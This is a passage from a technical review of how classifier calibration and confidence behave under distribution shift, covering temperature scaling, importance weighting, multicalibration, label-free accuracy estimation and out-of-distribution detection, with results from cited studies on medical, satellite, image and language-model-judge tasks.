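Temperature scaling is the most widely used recalibration method. A neural network computes a raw output, called a logit, for each possible answer and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before this conversion. The developer chooses T to minimise log loss on labelled cases not used in training. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two answers, dividing the logits by T also divides the log-odds by T, so a T of 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75. The order of the logits stays the same, so the selected answers and their accuracy do not change.

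Temperature scaling assumes that the temperature that suits the calibration data also suits the target. For the one-feature predictor, the best temperature T at the source is 1, because the scores are already calibrated there. At the hospital with 60% agreement, the best T is 5.4, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.6. At the hospital with 10% agreement, no positive T gives the right scores, because dividing the logits by a positive number cannot reverse their ranking.

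*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) derives a similar formula for models that classify the nodes of a network, such as articles linked by citations. Under simplifying assumptions, a prediction with log-odds t has confidence σ(t) on the source data, where σ converts log-odds into a probability. After the shift, its accuracy is σ(κt), where κ depends on how often linked nodes belong to the same class and on how informative their features are. The best temperature T is 1/κ, so if κ is 0.5, confidence is too high and T should be 2.

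In this model, the target accuracy alone determines the temperature. On five real networks, choosing the temperature with the true labels restored calibration every time. Bahi's method for estimating the accuracy without labels halved the calibration gap on synthetic shifts but was unreliable on the real networks. Temperature scaling was therefore flexible enough for these networks, and the difficulty was finding the right temperature without labels.

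### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, a developer can make the source data resemble the target before recalibrating. Each source case gets a weight w(x), which is how common its input is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. For any loss, the weighted average over the source then equals the ordinary average over the target:

E_target[loss] = E_source[w(x) · loss]

If 80% of the patients who score 0.7 at the new hospital are younger, each younger patient among the earlier 100 from the source gets a weight of 1.6 and each older one gets 0.4. The weighted share who are ill is (1.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 45)/100, or 58%, which is the right score for these patients in the target.

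Reweighting works only if p(y|x) stays the same, every kind of target case occurs in the source, and the developer estimates the weights well. It becomes unstable when some weights are large. If only one of the 100 source patients were younger, that patient's diagnosis would largely determine the new score.

Afrin and Shihab tested these conditions separately on language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. They first used the judges' real scores to build an artificial covariate shift, where weighting should help. Weighting reduced the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, close to the 0.257 achieved with the true weights. They then tried real changes of task, such as from mathematics problems to summaries, and the Brier score was 0.362 with and without weighting.

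The likely reason was that the source and target questions barely overlapped. A simple classifier could almost always tell them apart by their wording, with a median AUROC of 1. No source question resembled the target questions much more than any other did, so the weights were nearly equal once the largest were capped, as is standard. Afrin and Shihab note that another way of representing the text might show more overlap.

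### Calibration in several training domains

Developers who have data from several hospitals can compare a predictor's calibration across them. In an example from Wald and colleagues, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true rate of 0.85 at one hospital and 0.95 at another. The predictor may be relying on a feature whose meaning changes from place to place.

In the two training sets of coloured digits, the predictor that uses both digit and colour gives a positive label a probability of 0.65 when only the colour indicates one. Such images are positive 75% of the time in the set where colour and label agree more often, and 57% of the time in the other. The predictor that uses the digit alone is calibrated in both sets, and stays calibrated when the link between colour and label reverses.

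Wald and colleagues prove a general result for linear classifiers whose features follow bell curves within each class. Some features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while others are spurious. If the classifier is calibrated on more than twice as many training domains as there are spurious features, and the domains differ enough from one another, it gives the spurious features no weight. It is then calibrated on every other domain of the same form. With ten spurious features, this requires at least 21 training domains, and the proof assumes unlimited data from each. Wald and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as motivation for their method rather than a full justification.

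One method adds a penalty for calibration error in each training domain. A constant predictor can also avoid this penalty, so the method keeps the ordinary loss, which rewards informative predictions. Further training with the penalty raised accuracy on tumour images from an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%.

These gains suggest that the penalty discouraged reliance on unstable features, but higher accuracy does not directly show that probabilities were calibrated in the new places. The clearest link between calibration and accuracy comes from the coloured digits, where average ECE on the training domains correlated at −0.92 with accuracy on the test images across 300 models.

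### Multicalibration

A developer with data from only one hospital can still check calibration in different groups of its patients. This is the idea behind multicalibration, which researchers first developed to stop predictors from being systematically wrong about minorities. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, apply it to distribution shift. They choose a collection of functions c, each of which gives weights to patients, and require for every one of them that

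|E[c(x) · (y − s(x))]| ≤ α

where y is the label, s(x) is the score and α is a small tolerance. Suppose c is 1 for younger patients and 0 for older ones. In the example where both groups score 0.7, younger patients are half of the total and their scores are 0.2 too high, so the left side is 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.01, the predictor fails. The training algorithm searches for such failures by fitting a regression to the predictor's errors, adjusts the scores, and repeats until it finds no more.

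The connection to shift takes one line. If w(x) is the importance weight for some target, then

E_target[y − s(x)] = E_source[w(x) · (y − s(x))]

If w is in the collection, the right side is at most α in absolute value, so the average score on the target is within α of the target's positive rate. The developer does not need to know the target in advance, so one predictor can serve many hospitals.

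The guarantee assumes that p(y|x) stays the same and that the collection contains the relevant weights, or something close to them. It covers only the average score, because Kim and colleagues use the weaker of two definitions, often called multiaccuracy. The stronger definition applies the same condition separately to the cases at each score, and the same argument then gives calibration on the target.

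To test the method, Kim and colleagues trained a predictor of 15-year mortality on one US health survey and applied it to another. The first survey had 20,050 adults, of whom 27.7% died within 15 years. The second had 19,738, of whom 17.6% died. An ordinary predictor's average prediction was off by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 after multicalibration. Among people aged 18 to 24, whose actual mortality was 2.2%, the error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8. But among people aged 75 and over, it rose from 0.5 points to 2.2.

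The choice of functions mattered more under larger shifts. In a second test, on voting data, the researchers artificially exaggerated the difference between source and target. A version of multicalibration that used decision trees to search for errors did well when a tree had generated the shift, but had considerable errors when a logistic model had generated it. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to groups that depend on the label as well as the input, in order to address more than covariate shift.

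### Image classifiers under shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested how well ordinary classifiers stay calibrated by applying 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths, to two standard photo collections. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images gave a low ECE under weak distortions, but the ECE rose considerably as the distortions became stronger. Under strong distortions, the best method was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Five networks gave most of the benefit, and enlarging a single network did not have the same effect.

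Calibrating models on source data can help even when they remain miscalibrated on the target. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model with one trained to be robust, after calibrating both on source data. Across 11 datasets with natural shifts, the combination was right on 74.5% of target cases, compared with 65.2% for the standard model and 72.3% for the robust one. The individual models were usually still very miscalibrated on the target, but calibrating them first stopped an overconfident model from dominating the average.

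Artificial distortions may not represent the changes that occur in real use, so Roschewitz and colleagues studied real changes of scanner, location, population and laboratory procedure, using 420 models on eight tasks. They recalibrated the models with several methods, sometimes adding pictures of textures unrelated to the task. For single models, adding these pictures improved calibration under shift with every method. Adding about a tenth as many pictures as there were in the ordinary calibration set worked well.

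This improvement often worsened calibration on the source. A plausible explanation is that no answer is right for a picture of a texture, so including such pictures lowers the model's confidence in general. Lower confidence helps where the model would be overconfident, but it can make the model underconfident on familiar images.

Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and ensembling improved calibration further. The texture pictures often made ensembles worse. The best approach was to calibrate each network on ordinary source data and then average their predictions.

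Pretraining does not always help, though. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, 15 of them pretrained, on four datasets of satellite and aerial images. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on those numbers. They chose the temperature using 400 clean images per dataset, then added artificial clouds to the test images.

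On clean images, the average ECE was below 0.04 both for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and for those pretrained on everyday photos. With clouds at the third of five strengths, mean accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite and aerial encoders and 0.241 for the everyday-photo encoders. After temperature scaling, the values were 0.403 and 0.251. This is to be expected when the temperature is fit to clean images, because the classifiers were already close to calibrated on those images and needed little correction.

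As alternatives, Lehmann and colleagues tried ensembles and a Gaussian process, a type of model that represents its uncertainty about the function it is learning. The ensembles helped only partly, perhaps because their members shared the same encoder and differed only in the final classifier. The Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

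A developer also could not solve the problem by picking the encoder with the best calibration on clean images, because the encoders' ranking by ECE on those images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud (rank correlation 0.07). Accuracy is not a dependable guide either. Lehmann and colleagues cite Minderer and colleagues (2021) and Tao and colleagues for the finding that accuracy and calibration are related mainly among high-performing models, and that this relation does not carry over between datasets.

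### Recalibrating language-model judges

Temperature scaling on source data was more useful in Afrin and Shihab's main test. They asked language models for the probability that another model's answer was correct, on eight kinds of task with 40 questions each. For every pair of tasks, they fitted a correction on one and tested it on 24 questions from the other. Eight judges gave 448 such transfers. (Further judges and a second set of answers brought the total to 1,176.)

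Some of the corrections used Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to the log-odds, whereas temperature scaling fits only a slope. The last column of the table gives the share of transfers in which the correction worsened the Brier score.

| Correction | Average ECE on the target | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | |
| Temperature, one source task | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature, all seven other tasks | 0.271 | 17% |
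| Platt, one source task | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt with importance weights | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt with a label-shift correction | 0.439 | 49% |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt, 16 target labels | 0.257 | 12% |

Unlike the satellite classifiers, these judges had a large error from the start. Part of it was probably common to all the tasks, so a temperature fitted on one task could reduce it on another. The offset in Platt scaling also reflects how often answers are correct in the source task, which can be quite different in the target. The label-shift correction is meant to adjust for such differences. It helped in an artificial test with a pure label shift, but on the real transfers it did worse than leaving the scores alone.

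Stronger judges benefited less from corrections fitted on another task. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on a source task worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on target labels improved it on average.

Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in accuracy between the two tasks is a weak predictor of whether a correction will fail. The correlation between this difference and the change in Brier score was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it dropped to 0.09 for the second set of answers. Measuring the difference also requires target labels, and their results suggest that 16 labels are better used to fit a temperature.

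### What the binned ECE gets wrong

Most of these results rely on the ECE, which has two opposite faults. On small test sets it tends to be too high. Even if a predictor is perfectly calibrated, the share of right answers in each bin differs a little from the average confidence by chance. The ECE adds up the sizes of these gaps, so they cannot cancel. With n answers in a bin at confidence c, the expected gap is about

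0.8 · √(c(1 − c)/n)

Afrin and Shihab divided 24 questions into four bins of six. With so few questions per bin, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an average ECE of about 0.16 if its scores were near 0.5, and about 0.11 if they were near 0.9. Some of the 0.254 ECE that remained after scaling with target labels may therefore be noise. They use the Brier score and log loss as their main measures, and interpret the ECE only as an average over many transfers. They cite Roelofs and colleagues (2022), who found that an ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased.

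With 1,000 cases in 15 equally full bins, the same formula gives at most about 0.05. Noise therefore can't explain an ECE of 0.40 on the cloudy satellite images.

The ECE can also be too low, because errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.8 to 0.9. Half of its answers have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 91% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 79% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every confidence in it is wrong by 0.10. Narrower bins would reveal these errors, but each would contain fewer cases, making its measured accuracy noisier.

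Studies also draw their bins differently. Lehmann and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Afrin and Shihab used four with equal numbers of cases. ECE values are therefore comparable within either study, but not between them.

A simulation can show how much of an ECE is noise. The developer draws random labels from the predictor's probabilities and computes the ECE with the same bins. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated predictor would produce. An observed ECE well above that range is evidence of miscalibration.

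### Good calibration can hide useless scores

A more basic objection is that a perfect measure of calibration would still not measure usefulness. The constant predictor is the extreme case.

Lehmann and colleagues' results include a milder case. One of their encoders had no pretraining and computed random features of each image. On clean images, it was 73.9% accurate, compared with 84.7% for the satellite encoders, but its ECE was almost as good, at 0.039 compared with 0.034. The difference in accuracy would be barely noticeable from ECE alone.

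Calibration still matters despite this objection, because a doctor who acts on a probability needs it to be right. But developers should report calibration alongside a measure that improves when predictions are more informative, such as the Brier score or AUROC.

Recalibration can accidentally produce a nearly constant predictor. In Afrin and Shihab's test, 20.3% of the Platt corrections from source tasks had a slope below 0.01, which gives almost every answer the same score. They attribute this to the small samples and to source tasks in which nearly all answers were correct or nearly all were wrong. A developer can detect this without target labels by checking the spread of the corrected scores.

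## Lowering confidence when accuracy falls

A model that can't stay calibrated on new data may still give a useful warning if its confidence falls with its accuracy. The warning is more useful when the two move together more closely. Average confidence may fall whenever accuracy does, it may fall by the same amount, or confidence may be lower on the cases the model gets wrong.

### What each kind of tracking allows

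Suppose a hospital knows only that its X-ray model's average confidence falls whenever accuracy does. As long as average confidence holds steady, the hospital can assume that accuracy has not dropped. If confidence falls from 90% to 80% after the hospital buys a new scanner, a radiologist should label a sample of recent X-rays to measure accuracy, which could be 85% or 50%.

If the model's confidence falls in line with its accuracy, the hospital can estimate accuracy without new labels and stop using the model if the estimate is too low.

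Neither property helps with an individual patient. To help there, a model needs to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so that a radiologist can check the least confident answers first. AUROC_f measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A model that gives every answer the same confidence can have an average confidence that matches its accuracy, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A model can also separate right from wrong answers perfectly while its average confidence is far too high. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% at a new hospital, where it has 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one. Its average confidence is about 97%, but a radiologist who checked every answer with confidence below 97% would catch all the mistakes.

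### Confidence usually falls, but not by a fixed amount

*Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence* (Qadeer, Chau and colleagues, 2021) compared text and image classifiers on familiar data, on data from elsewhere and on familiar data with increasing amounts of noise. Average confidence nearly always fell on the data from elsewhere. But for the same fall in confidence, accuracy could fall by very different amounts. On newsgroup posts about new topics, a text classifier's confidence fell from 96% to 87% and its accuracy from 90% to 7%. Replacing random words in familiar posts until confidence reached the same 87% left accuracy at 59%.

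The newsgroup test probably exaggerates the contrast. The new topics had no labels, so the researchers paired each one with a neighbouring topic from the training list, which gave the classifier little basis for choosing the "right" answer. In another test, the task was to decide how one sentence relates to another. Only the source of the sentences changed, so the same labels still applied. Confidence fell from 88% to 79%, and accuracy was 51% on the new sentences and 52% with an equivalent amount of noise.

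Confidence can even rise when it should fall. One network trained on handwritten digits approached 100% confidence on pure noise and on images of a single shade.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If confidence were calibrated on the target, its average would equal the accuracy there. Most networks are overconfident, so the average is usually too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the change in average confidence instead:

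estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (source confidence − target confidence)

If a model has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on the source, and its average confidence drops to 85% on the target, its estimated target accuracy is also 10 points lower, at 80%. Using the difference between the two confidences removes any overconfidence that is the same on the source and the target.

The developer can refine the estimate to allow for accuracy falling faster than confidence. They distort labelled source images in various ways, record how far accuracy and confidence fall under each distortion, and fit a line to the results. If accuracy typically falls two points for each one-point drop in confidence, the estimate in the example becomes 70%. The distorted images keep their original labels, so the developer doesn't need to label any new data.

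Guillory and colleagues tested these estimates with 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The target datasets included sketches, artworks and video frames of the same kinds of objects. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Average confidence on the target was off by 9.2 points, the simple difference by 7.2 and the fitted line by 5.0. Several general measures of the distance between two datasets did no better than average confidence.

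The method did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of undistorted photos chosen because a classifier got them wrong. Accuracy was 87 points lower than on ordinary photos, and the fitted line's estimate was off by 39 points. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead of distortions reduced the error to 29 points, still far too large for the estimate to be useful.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy by counting confident answers instead of averaging confidence. If a model is right on 80% of source cases, they find the confidence threshold that 80% of its source answers exceed. If that threshold is 0.7 and only 65% of target answers exceed it, the estimated accuracy on the target is 65%. One advantage is that this estimate can fall to zero, while average confidence can't fall below 50% when there are two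 options.

Across their image and language datasets, this method was usually two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But every method they tried did worse when the target contained new kinds of things from familiar categories. On Living-17, a dataset of 17 animal categories, the difference-of-confidences method was off by 10.1 points for familiar kinds of animal and 25.7 points for new ones. The best version of the threshold method was off by 4.2 and 11.4 points, respectively.

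### Why no estimate works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to calculate the target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift determine p(y|x) on the target. They point out that covariate shift and label shift can produce the same target inputs but different accuracies.

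Suppose half of the source patients have pneumonia, and the shadow appears in 80% of them and 10% of the others. A predictor that answers "pneumonia" whenever it finds the shadow is right 85% of the time. If it is calibrated, its confidence is 0.89 for patients with the shadow and 0.82 for the rest. At a new hospital, 66% of X-rays show the shadow, up from 45%. Accuracy rises to 86.5% if this is a covariate shift, but falls to 82% if it is a label shift, in which case 80% of the patients now have pneumonia.

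Average confidence rises to 86.5% in both cases, because the X-rays are the same. Under label shift, confidence therefore rises when it should fall, even though the predictor was perfectly calibrated on the source. A developer who knew that the labels had shifted could correct the scores, but can't tell from the X-rays alone which kind of shift has happened.

### Newer estimates

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, look at each class separately, which adds information that average confidence leaves out. Networks trained on unbalanced data often mistake rare classes for common ones but seldom do the reverse, so they tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single correction for all classes can make average confidence match accuracy on the source data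 and still leave both errors in place. The accuracy estimate then fails if the target data has a different mix of classes.

They tested their approach on 197 shifts, most of them artificial distortions. The difference of confidences had an average error of 10.4 points, and a separate correction for each class lowered it only to 9.8. For the threshold method, using a separate threshold for each class reduced the error from 4.4 points to 3.5, and first rescaling confidence for each class reduced it further to 2.9. In a harder test, where the target contained only the two rarest classes, the average error was 27.0 points with shared corrections and 21.7 with separate ones.

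A second model can also help estimate accuracy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that a model's own outputs are poor evidence of its accuracy once the shift has biased them. They combine its predictions with those of CLIP, a model trained on images and text from many sources, and estimate accuracy from how well the original model agrees with the combination. The average error was 6.5 points, barely better than the 6.7 of the best existing method, and it rose to 7.3 with a similar model in place of CLIP. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) reports that adding a measure of how widely predictions spread across the classes works better than using confidence alone. This measure could expose a model that confidently gives nearly every input the same answer.

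### Why some networks become cautious unaided

Many networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, even though developers do not usually train them to. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often drifts towards the best constant prediction, which is the one that would minimise average training loss if the network ignored its input. For an ordinary classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data.

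Each layer of a network multiplies its input, a list of numbers that represents the image or text, by a matrix of learned weights. It then usually adds fixed numbers called biases and passes the result on. The explanation is that training tends to produce weights that respond strongly to only a few patterns, and an unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well. The multiplication then gives smaller numbers, which shrink further in later layers, while the biases stay the same size and come to dominate the output. Kang and colleagues computed what their networks would output if the representation at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant prediction.

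With two answers, we can picture the last step as

log-odds = signal from the input + bias

Suppose 30% of the training patients had pneumonia, and the bias alone gives a score of 0.3. A familiar X-ray might add enough signal to raise the score to 0.9. With half of that signal the score would be 0.66, with a quarter 0.48, and with none 0.3.

Kang and colleagues also analysed simplified deep networks mathematically. In these networks, training pushes each layer towards responding to a single direction, so a representation that misses this direction at any layer produces a small final output. The analysis connects the bias to the best constant only if the training cases closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

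The experiments used eight datasets and both convolutional networks and transformers. The shifts included distorted photos, sketches and artworks, household objects in different visual styles, skin images from other countries, blurred faces, new kinds of animals and objects, and product reviews by new users. The researchers measured how unusual each shifted dataset was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could tell the two apart, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the constant.

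Some networks predicted a number and a margin of uncertainty, and the margin grew on unfamiliar inputs. This counts against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink. The evidence from product reviews is weaker, because the researchers kept only the reviews that the model misclassified. Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers even without a shift, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the constant.

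There are exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits specifically to fool a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant. The altered images produced larger internal representations than the originals, perhaps because the alterations matched the network's weights so well. Another network, which estimated age from photos of faces, drifted towards the constant when the photos were blurred, but gave higher ages instead when they contained scattered noisy pixels. The researchers suspect that it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. A very strange input can therefore still produce a strong signal if it contains something the network has learned to use.

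Other networks' outputs keep growing instead of drifting to a constant. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. At x = 200, one network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000, and its output would keep growing linearly with x. Rocha and colleagues expect this kind of growth from networks that predict an unbounded number and don't normalise their internal signals. A classifier's probabilities can't grow without limit, but its confidence can still approach 100% far from its training data.

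### New members of familiar categories

The most detailed test of whether confidence tracks accuracy on new kinds of things is the August 2026 study by Su and colleagues. They trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", using only some of the subtypes in each. They then tested the classifiers on new photos of those subtypes and on photos of subtypes left out of training. Every test photo still belonged to one of the categories the classifiers had learned.

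The study used five architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to the more modern ViT and ConvNeXt. On most datasets, accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower on the unseen subtypes, but average confidence was only 7 to 16 points lower. The exception was an iNaturalist dataset with thousands of species in 25 biological orders, where accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4. Calibration got worse for every model on every dataset.

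The table gives the results for one architecture, ResNet-50. Arrows lead from seen to unseen subtypes.

| | ImageNet-25 | Living-17 | Nonliving-26 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% → 61% | 89% → 57% | 84% → 45% | 76% → 64% |
| Average confidence | 93% → 82% | 93% → 84% | 88% → 72% | 87% → 83% |
| Confidence lost on unseen subtypes (points) | 10.8 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| Confidence lost on corrupted images (points) | 18.6 | 19.0 | 23.1 | 8.3 |
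| AUROC_f | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.93 → 0.75 | 0.92 → 0.76 | 0.90 → 0.85 |

The two rows on lost confidence compare unseen subtypes with blur, noise and other damage that lowers accuracy by the same amount. Their reference accuracy differs slightly from that in the rows above. Su and colleagues applied 15 types of corruption at five strengths to photos of seen subtypes, then estimated how much each type would lower confidence at the strength that reduced accuracy as much as unseen subtypes did. The iNaturalist figure rests on only three types, because few were mild enough to match the small loss of accuracy there.

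These classifiers' confidence therefore fell more in response to visible damage than to a new kind of animal or object. Even with damage, it fell too little to meet the strict form of confidence tracking, since on ImageNet-25 accuracy dropped by about 30 points and confidence by only 18.6 points.

This is consistent with Kang and colleagues, who found a drift towards the constant on Living-17 and Nonliving-26 as well. Confidence fell on unseen subtypes in both studies, but in the newer one it fell much less than accuracy did. Weak signals could also explain why damage to an image might have more effect than an unfamiliar subtype. Heavy blur removes the patterns that a network responds to, while a sharp photo of an unfamiliar animal still has fur, eyes and legs. Su and colleagues did not measure signal strength, but they found that in the networks' internal representations, unseen subtypes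 were no further from the training categories than seen subtypes were.

The difference between how models respond to corrupted images and to unseen subtypes may be smaller in the models developers use today. Su and colleagues trained every network in their main experiments from scratch, whereas many practical systems start from a pretrained network. When they used a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, confidence fell by 0.52 points for each point of accuracy lost on unseen subtypes, compared with 0.37 without pretraining. On corrupted images it fell by 0.56, nearly the same amount. The gap narrowed partly because confidence responded less to corruption than it did without pretraining. Calibration error on unseen subtypes still rose by 12.8 points with pretraining, compared with 19.2 without it.

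Accuracy and calibration on unseen subtypes were also better where the training data was more varied. ImageNet-25 has 117 subtypes of dog in its training data, and accuracy on unseen subtypes of dog was 96%, with a calibration error of 2 points. For big cats, which have only three subtypes in the training data, accuracy on unseen subtypes was 5%, about what guessing among 25 categories would give, and the calibration error was 81 points. To test whether variety was the cause, the researchers increased the number of subtypes from one to four while keeping the number of training images per category fixed. This reduced the rise in calibration error on unseen subtypes from 31 points to 23.

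### Confidence can fall too far

Lowering confidence is an improvement only if the drop is about the right size. If a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 85% and its average confidence drops from 90% to 60%, it satisfies the weak form of confidence tracking. But its confidence is now 25 points too low, and it would have been only 5 points too high if it had stayed at 90%. A doctor who ignored every answer with confidence below 70% might discard mostly correct answers.

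In the subtype study, a temperature chosen with labels from the unseen subtypes reduced the calibration error on those subtypes to between 2 and 5 points. On seen subtypes, the same temperature made the model underconfident and raised the error to about 10 points. To avoid this, a developer would have to apply the temperature only to photos of unseen subtypes, which requires knowing which photos those are.

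ResNet-50's confidence only weakly separated unseen from seen subtypes, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.74. A threshold that falsely flagged 5% of seen subtypes correctly flagged at most 16% of unseen ones. A method based on distance between internal representations did slightly worse than chance.

### A cautious output can look normal

Rocha and colleagues argue that an output that drifts to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than a runaway one. If a model that estimates patients' ages returns 900, the error is obvious, but the average age in its training data looks like a reasonable answer even though it has nothing to do with the patient.

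A classifier's drift toward the best constant prediction may not even lower its confidence, because that prediction is very uncertain only if no label dominates the training data. If 1% of training patients had pneumonia, a network that has lost all useful signal outputs a score of 0.01, which means it answers "no pneumonia" with 99% confidence. A hospital that watched for low confidence would not notice the problem, even if many of the new patients were ill. It would be more likely to notice if it checked the spread of the scores.

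### Rescaling does not repair the order

On unseen subtypes, confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the table, AUROC_f fell by 0.05 on iNaturalist and by 0.15 to 0.18 on the other datasets. It was still well above 0.5, so checking the least confident answers first would still help find mistakes, but it would miss more of them. A system can also withhold answers that fall below a confidence cut-off. On ImageNet-25, the error rate among the remaining answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs, rose from 1% on seen subtypes to 20% on unseen ones.

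Lowering all confidence values while keeping their order can't reverse this loss, because a confident mistake still ranks above a less confident correct answer.

Su and colleagues treat temperature scaling as a rule of this kind. That is exactly right when there are two possible answers, but not when there are more, because the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, if one case has probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and another has 0.58, 0.42 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes their confidences from 0.6 and 0.58 to 0.46 and 0.54, reversing their order. But a developer who chooses the temperature to correct the size of the probabilities has no reason to expect these reversals to rank right answers above wrong ones. To do that reliably, the developer needs a better model or more information about each case.

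## Whether unfamiliar inputs alone should lower confidence

Confidence is meant to be the probability that the answer is right. When an input looks unlike the training data, a model should therefore lower its confidence only as much as the unfamiliarity makes a mistake more likely. Depending on the input, that can be a lot, a little or not at all.

### Novelty, error and ambiguity

People often conflate three questions about uncertainty: whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong, and whether the label itself is so uncertain that even the best possible predictor would often be wrong. Because an uncertain label always brings a high risk of error, only six of the eight combinations of answers are possible. The table gives an example of each for a pneumonia model.

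| | Familiar input | Novel input |
|---|---|---|
| Clear label, model right | A large, typical shadow on an X-ray from the training hospital | The same shadow on a darker image from a new scanner |
| Clear label, model wrong | A small shadow behind the heart, which radiologists notice but the model always misses | A healthy patient's implant, of a kind absent from training, which the model takes for pneumonia |
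| Uncertain label | A faint shadow that meant pneumonia in half of the training patients | The same faint shadow on an image from the new scanner |

Confidence should be high in the first row and low in the other two, regardless of column. A detector that responds only to novelty distinguishes the columns rather than the rows.

In practice, models make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but the relation can be loose. Kang and colleagues point out a limit of the score they used to measure how unusual a dataset is. If a test set contains only one kind of case from a varied training set, a classifier can easily tell the two sets apart, but the model will probably do well on the test set because it trained on such cases.

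### Unfamiliar compared with what?

"Unfamiliar" needs a more exact definition than the common one, which is that an input has a low estimated probability density, p(x), under the training distribution. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) shows why this definition fails. Suppose a sensor's readings normally follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A faulty sensor that always returns values very close to 0 produces a different distribution, but its readings have a higher density under the original curve than normal readings do on average.

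The same thing can happen with real data. Zhang and Wischik cite work by Nalisnick and colleagues, who trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher densities to photos of house numbers than to new photos from CIFAR-10.

Zhang and Wischik recommend comparing two densities. If LR is the density of an input in the new distribution divided by its density in the source, and a share α of all inputs comes from the new distribution, then

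P(new | x) = α · LR / (α · LR + 1 − α)

If 10% of inputs come from a new distribution, and a particular input is nine times as likely under that distribution as under the source, it has a 50% chance of being new. No other score separates the two distributions better than this likelihood ratio. But to compute it, a developer has to say what the new distribution looks like, and usually can't know that in advance.

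### Does a lack of evidence call for doubt?

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) treats low confidence far from the training data as a minimal requirement for any classifier. Low confidence could prompt a car's system to use another sensor, or a hospital's system to ask a doctor to check the diagnosis. The usual argument is that a model has no evidence about regions where it has seen no data, and so no grounds for preferring one label to another. The worst-case standard leads to the same conclusion if the labels in those regions could be anything.

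Taken strictly, this argument would rule out confidence even when it is justified. Nearly every new X-ray differs from every training X-ray, so a model that needed direct evidence about each input could never be confident. But predictions rest on rules, and some rules still hold where there is no training data. The small networks that learned to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3 were badly wrong at x = 200. A program that had learned the rule itself would return 40,000, and full confidence in that answer would be justified.

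*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives an example in which the data follow a repeating curve. One model assumed only that nearby inputs have similar outputs, and became uncertain outside the range of its data. Another assumed that the curve repeats, and stayed confident there. The second model had a lower mean squared error on held-out data (0.014 compared with 0.029), although the margins of error overlap. Its confidence was justified because the curve does repeat, even though that confidence made it useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

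The disagreement is therefore about how likely a rule is to carry over. Suppose a model's rule works on a new scanner's images with probability q. If it works, the model is right 95% of the time, and otherwise it does no better than a coin toss. Its confidence should then be

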